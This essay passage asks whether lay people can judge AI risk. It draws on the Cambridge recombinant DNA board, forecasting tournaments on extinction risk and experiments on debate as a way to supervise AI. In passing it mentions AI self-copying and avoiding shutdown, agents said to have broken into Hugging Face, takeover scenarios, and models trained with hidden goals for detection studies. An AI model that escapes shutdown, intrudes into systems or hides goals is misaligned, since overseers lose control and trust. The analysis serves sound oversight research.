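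In July 1976 the city council asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments, and the city manager then appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The chairman was a former mayor who sold heating oil. Other members included a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer, a former city councillor, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban policy at Tufts University and later wrote a history of the controversy. None of them did genetic research, though one was a doctor who knew about infectious diseases.

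The board members met for about four months and spent roughly a hundred hours on the question. Scientists from both sides testified, and the two sides argued their cases in a mock trial with the members as the jury. In January 1977 the members unanimously recommended that the P3 research go ahead, with more safeguards than the federal guidelines required. For example, they wanted laboratories to check whether the altered bacteria were surviving and escaping, and a city committee to oversee the work. The next month the council passed an ordinance along these lines, which also banned experiments at P4, the strictest level.

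The board treated accepting the risk as a decision for informed citizens, and didn't try to calculate the chance of an outbreak. It concluded in its report that a mostly lay group could learn enough to "reach a fair decision". The members were judging themselves, but later events have supported their conclusion. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, and the federal government began relaxing its rules within two years. The technique was soon used to make human insulin for diabetics, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

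The board's members learned enough to write detailed rules that scientists could work under, which is better evidence of good judgement than the good outcome. A board that tossed a coin would have had an even chance of letting the research go ahead, and the extra safeguards may have been unnecessary.

They also had an easier question to judge than whether AI will be hard to control. Scientists could use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that survives poorly outside the laboratory, and could test whether altered bacteria made mice ill. The bacteria would not look for gaps in the precautions, as an AI might. The city could also enforce its decision within its own borders, which was all the residents had asked for.

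Belgium later convened a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing the technology and wrote down how they thought Europe should develop and govern it. Unlike the Cambridge board, they didn't have to decide whether a particular project was too dangerous, so their judgment can't be checked against later events in the same way.

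### Forecasts that came due

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. *Expert Political Judgment*, his 2005 book, reports that specialists forecasting in their own field did about as well as experts from other fields who merely followed the news. Both groups struggled to beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. Undergraduates working from short briefings did worse, so some knowledge of a subject evidently helped, though specializing in it added little.

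Politics may be unusually hard to predict, so this finding may not apply to specialists in other subjects. In later tournaments, Tetlock found that some generalists, whom he called superforecasters, were consistently accurate on questions usually settled within about a year.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is one of the researchers, compared superforecasters with specialists on much longer-range questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Its 169 participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them online, at first with fellow superforecasters or fellow specialists. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

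*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

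The tournament is an imperfect test of people without a computing background, because the Forecasting Research Institute chose superforecasters for their accuracy, and some of them probably write software for a living. But they weren't AI specialists, and some of the questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, including four about AI. Three of these concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

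| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score that AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score that AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The four results were not independent, because they all depended on language models improving quickly. If we count them as one result, the experts thought it two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together, as if the results were independent, would raise that ratio to about 65.

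The AI experts' advantage over the superforecasters may not have come from knowing more about AI. Climate experts also expected more progress in their field than the superforecasters did, but they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the AI experts understood their field better than the climate experts understood theirs. Or perhaps people tend to work on technologies they expect to succeed, and in AI that optimism happened to be right.

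Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. A separate sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like the gap between the middle and third from bottom in a class of 100. The superforecasters' results therefore don't show that just anyone can match the experts, because superforecasters had practice in forecasting and had probably worked harder on their answers.

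Individually, neither they nor the experts beat a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

The institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The results are therefore little help to a novice who wants to follow Goldman's advice and use track records to decide whom to believe about extinction. One reason may be that the participants differed too little in accuracy for a correlation to show. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

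Another, simpler reason is that, as with the forecasts by Musk and Amodei, someone could have predicted the Olympiad medal to the month while knowing nothing about control. But a superforecaster who thought extinction unlikely mainly because AI was improving slowly should now raise that estimate, so benchmark scores can still matter indirectly.

In November 2025, the institute started a new panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and planned to survey them about once a month. The median expert forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability.

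The next questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, so if he does, the experts will again have been less wrong than the superforecasters about AI capability.

### Eight weeks of argument

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't understood the case for worrying about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, wasn't long enough for even a smart person to understand it. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and only one subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the exercise an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree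 work together to find out why.

Eleven sceptics took part, nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven people on the worried side were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere in three one-hour sessions. Everyone argued on an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

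| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Afterwards the most worried sceptic was still below the least worried member of the other group. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, which had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (A sixth also raised an estimate, to correct a typing error.)

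Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics also recognised the limits of their own knowledge. One, who was forecasting the price of computing power, wrote, "I'm operating completely outside of my area of expertise here". The studies of easy science articles suggest that non-experts would do much worse at this, but superforecasters have years of practice at noticing when they are guessing.

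The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly and could defend their views, so the results are weak evidence of how an undecided person would respond to the same eight weeks. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the eleven worried participants, and a different group might have had more or less success.

Like the answers to AI Impacts' survey, the estimates are about something narrower than losing control. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy. An AI takeover that kept several billion people comfortable wouldn't count.

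On another question, closer to the control claim, participants estimated when AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining what happens in the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median estimate was 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, so those four centuries don't come from a disagreement about whether AI will be clever. The sceptics' low estimates therefore can't rest mainly on expecting AI to stay weak all century, and their mistakes about benchmarks may matter less than they seem to. The sceptics did expect a much longer wait for AI that far exceeds people at everything, including physical tasks.

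The gap nearly closed when the forecasts covered the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median worried participant a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population.

The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. Only the question about goals is mainly about machine learning. The difficulty of killing everyone depends partly on biology and logistics, and society's response depends on politics.

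These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system. Learning to program wouldn't show anyone which starting point is better.

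Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible events before 2030 that might bring the groups closer together. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar organisation that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning whether this had happened would, on average, reduce the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

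That change is small partly because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks some worrying event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The weighted average is still 1% (0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%). The event would more than triple the sceptic's estimate but leave it far below 20%.

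The eleven sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them, so asking them again would be worthwhile now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

The two groups' final medians differ by a factor of more than 150, but the participants didn't necessarily want different policies. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote. Another thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of most people dying was 1% or 25%. A legislator whose break-even risk is below 1% doesn't need to settle which of those two figures is right before voting.

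People newer to the subject change their minds much faster. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard followed by a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if people develop it unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Those who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. The event had a bigger effect on the audience than eight weeks had on the sceptics. But nobody knows the true probability, so nobody can say whether the audience became more accurate or was just impressed.

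### Judging between two debaters

To test whether an argument makes people more accurate, experimenters have to use questions with known answers. AI safety researchers have run several such experiments because they want to know whether people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A supervisor might still be able to judge between two such systems that argue against each other. Geoffrey Irving, who now puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, proposed this method with two colleagues in 2018. It should work if lying is harder than exposing a lie.

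*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and were about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges hadn't. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both could quote short passages from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. For comparison, some judges heard only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

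Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates but only 74% of sessions with one adviser, even though the debates were about a third shorter. Before hearing any arguments, they had almost always given each answer close to a 50% chance.

The scoring gave judges a reason to be honest about their doubts. A judge who ended with probability *p* on the correct answer, after choosing to continue *t* times, scored

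log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

Judges lost about 0.15 points for putting 90% on the right answer and about 3.3 for putting 90% on the wrong one. The second term in the score discouraged them from prolonging the debate, but some were too hasty. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, before either debater could correct them.

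In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question with language models as debaters. People who saw only the question and two answers were right 60% of the time. Accuracy was 78% with one adviser and 88% with two debaters, close to the 89% that earlier researchers reported for people who could read the story. More persuasive debaters made language-model judges more accurate, but a more persuasive lone adviser made them less accurate.

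These results are impressive, but the judges lacked only the text of the story. Someone who hasn't read a story can still understand a sentence quoted from it, so a debater who finds the right sentence can more or less settle the argument. A person without a computing background who is shown a line of code or a theorem about reward functions may not understand it, even if it is the decisive evidence. The judges in these experiments also knew that software had checked the quotations. In a dispute about what training does to a system's goals, a listener usually has to take both sides' word for what the evidence is.

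*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing how people judge claims when they lack the relevant knowledge. The study asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The debaters were language models with access to scientific sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with one adviser.

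When a judge began with the right answer and a single adviser argued against it, the judge still had the right answer afterwards in only 49.3% of cases. Someone who forms a view of AI risk from one long interview, whether with LeCun or with Yudkowsky, is in much the same position as a judge with one adviser.

Rahman and colleagues also compared the judges' confidence with how often they were right, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence a person states and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges who had heard a debate did slightly better than that, scoring 0.231, while those who had heard one adviser did worse, scoring 0.335.

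*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the best test so far of judges who lack knowledge of the subject, rather than access to a text the debaters can see. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary ones. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a specific claim, each writing three passages of up to 100 words, and a non-expert chose between them.

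Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after they heard from one adviser. It started below 50% in the debates partly because the researchers wanted about half of the judges to hold a false belief about the general topic. The improvement after a debate was statistically significant, but the judges still weren't very accurate. The debate percentages are consistent with 92 judges, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. With so few judges, the true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing.

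| Experiment | What the judges lacked | Without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | A story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | A story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Medical knowledge and sources | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of an obscure scientific topic | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

The experiments differ in too many ways to compare exactly, but in all of them judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. An adviser who was wrong half the time didn't help judges who lacked the relevant knowledge, but did help judges who hadn't seen a text, presumably because even a dishonest adviser has to reveal some of it.

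When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when groups of two to four people discussed the debate, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. This is awkward for supporters of citizens' panels, which depend on discussion, although these groups talked for only three to ten minutes, while the Cambridge board had a hundred hours and could call witnesses.

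People who felt sure of their choice were also right more often, though about one in four of them still picked the false claim. Of everyone who read a debate and chose alone, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

Someone who can't judge a technical debate might ask a chatbot to judge it. Carro and colleagues tried this with several language models, and debate helped some of them and seemed to harm others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests why. In tests on code and logic problems, one model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker one judged. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its criticisms as claims to check. Some judges checked much less when they had a critic.

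Human judges may well need to meet the same two conditions. The debate over AI control has plenty of critics who know more than a lay judge, but the judge can check only some of what they say. The debates in these experiments also had a correct side, whereas in a public debate about superintelligence both speakers may be wrong, and one may be more persuasive only because they speak better on television.

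None of these experiments compared programmers with non-programmers, and none tested judgements about the behaviour of AI systems. Researchers could do both, because they already train models with planted faults, such as a hidden goal, to see whether other specialists can find them. Two specialists could argue in front of judges who can program and judges who can't about whether a particular model has such a fault. The researchers would know the answer because they had trained the model. If the programmers did no better, it would be hard to justify telling people to learn to code before they take part in the debate.
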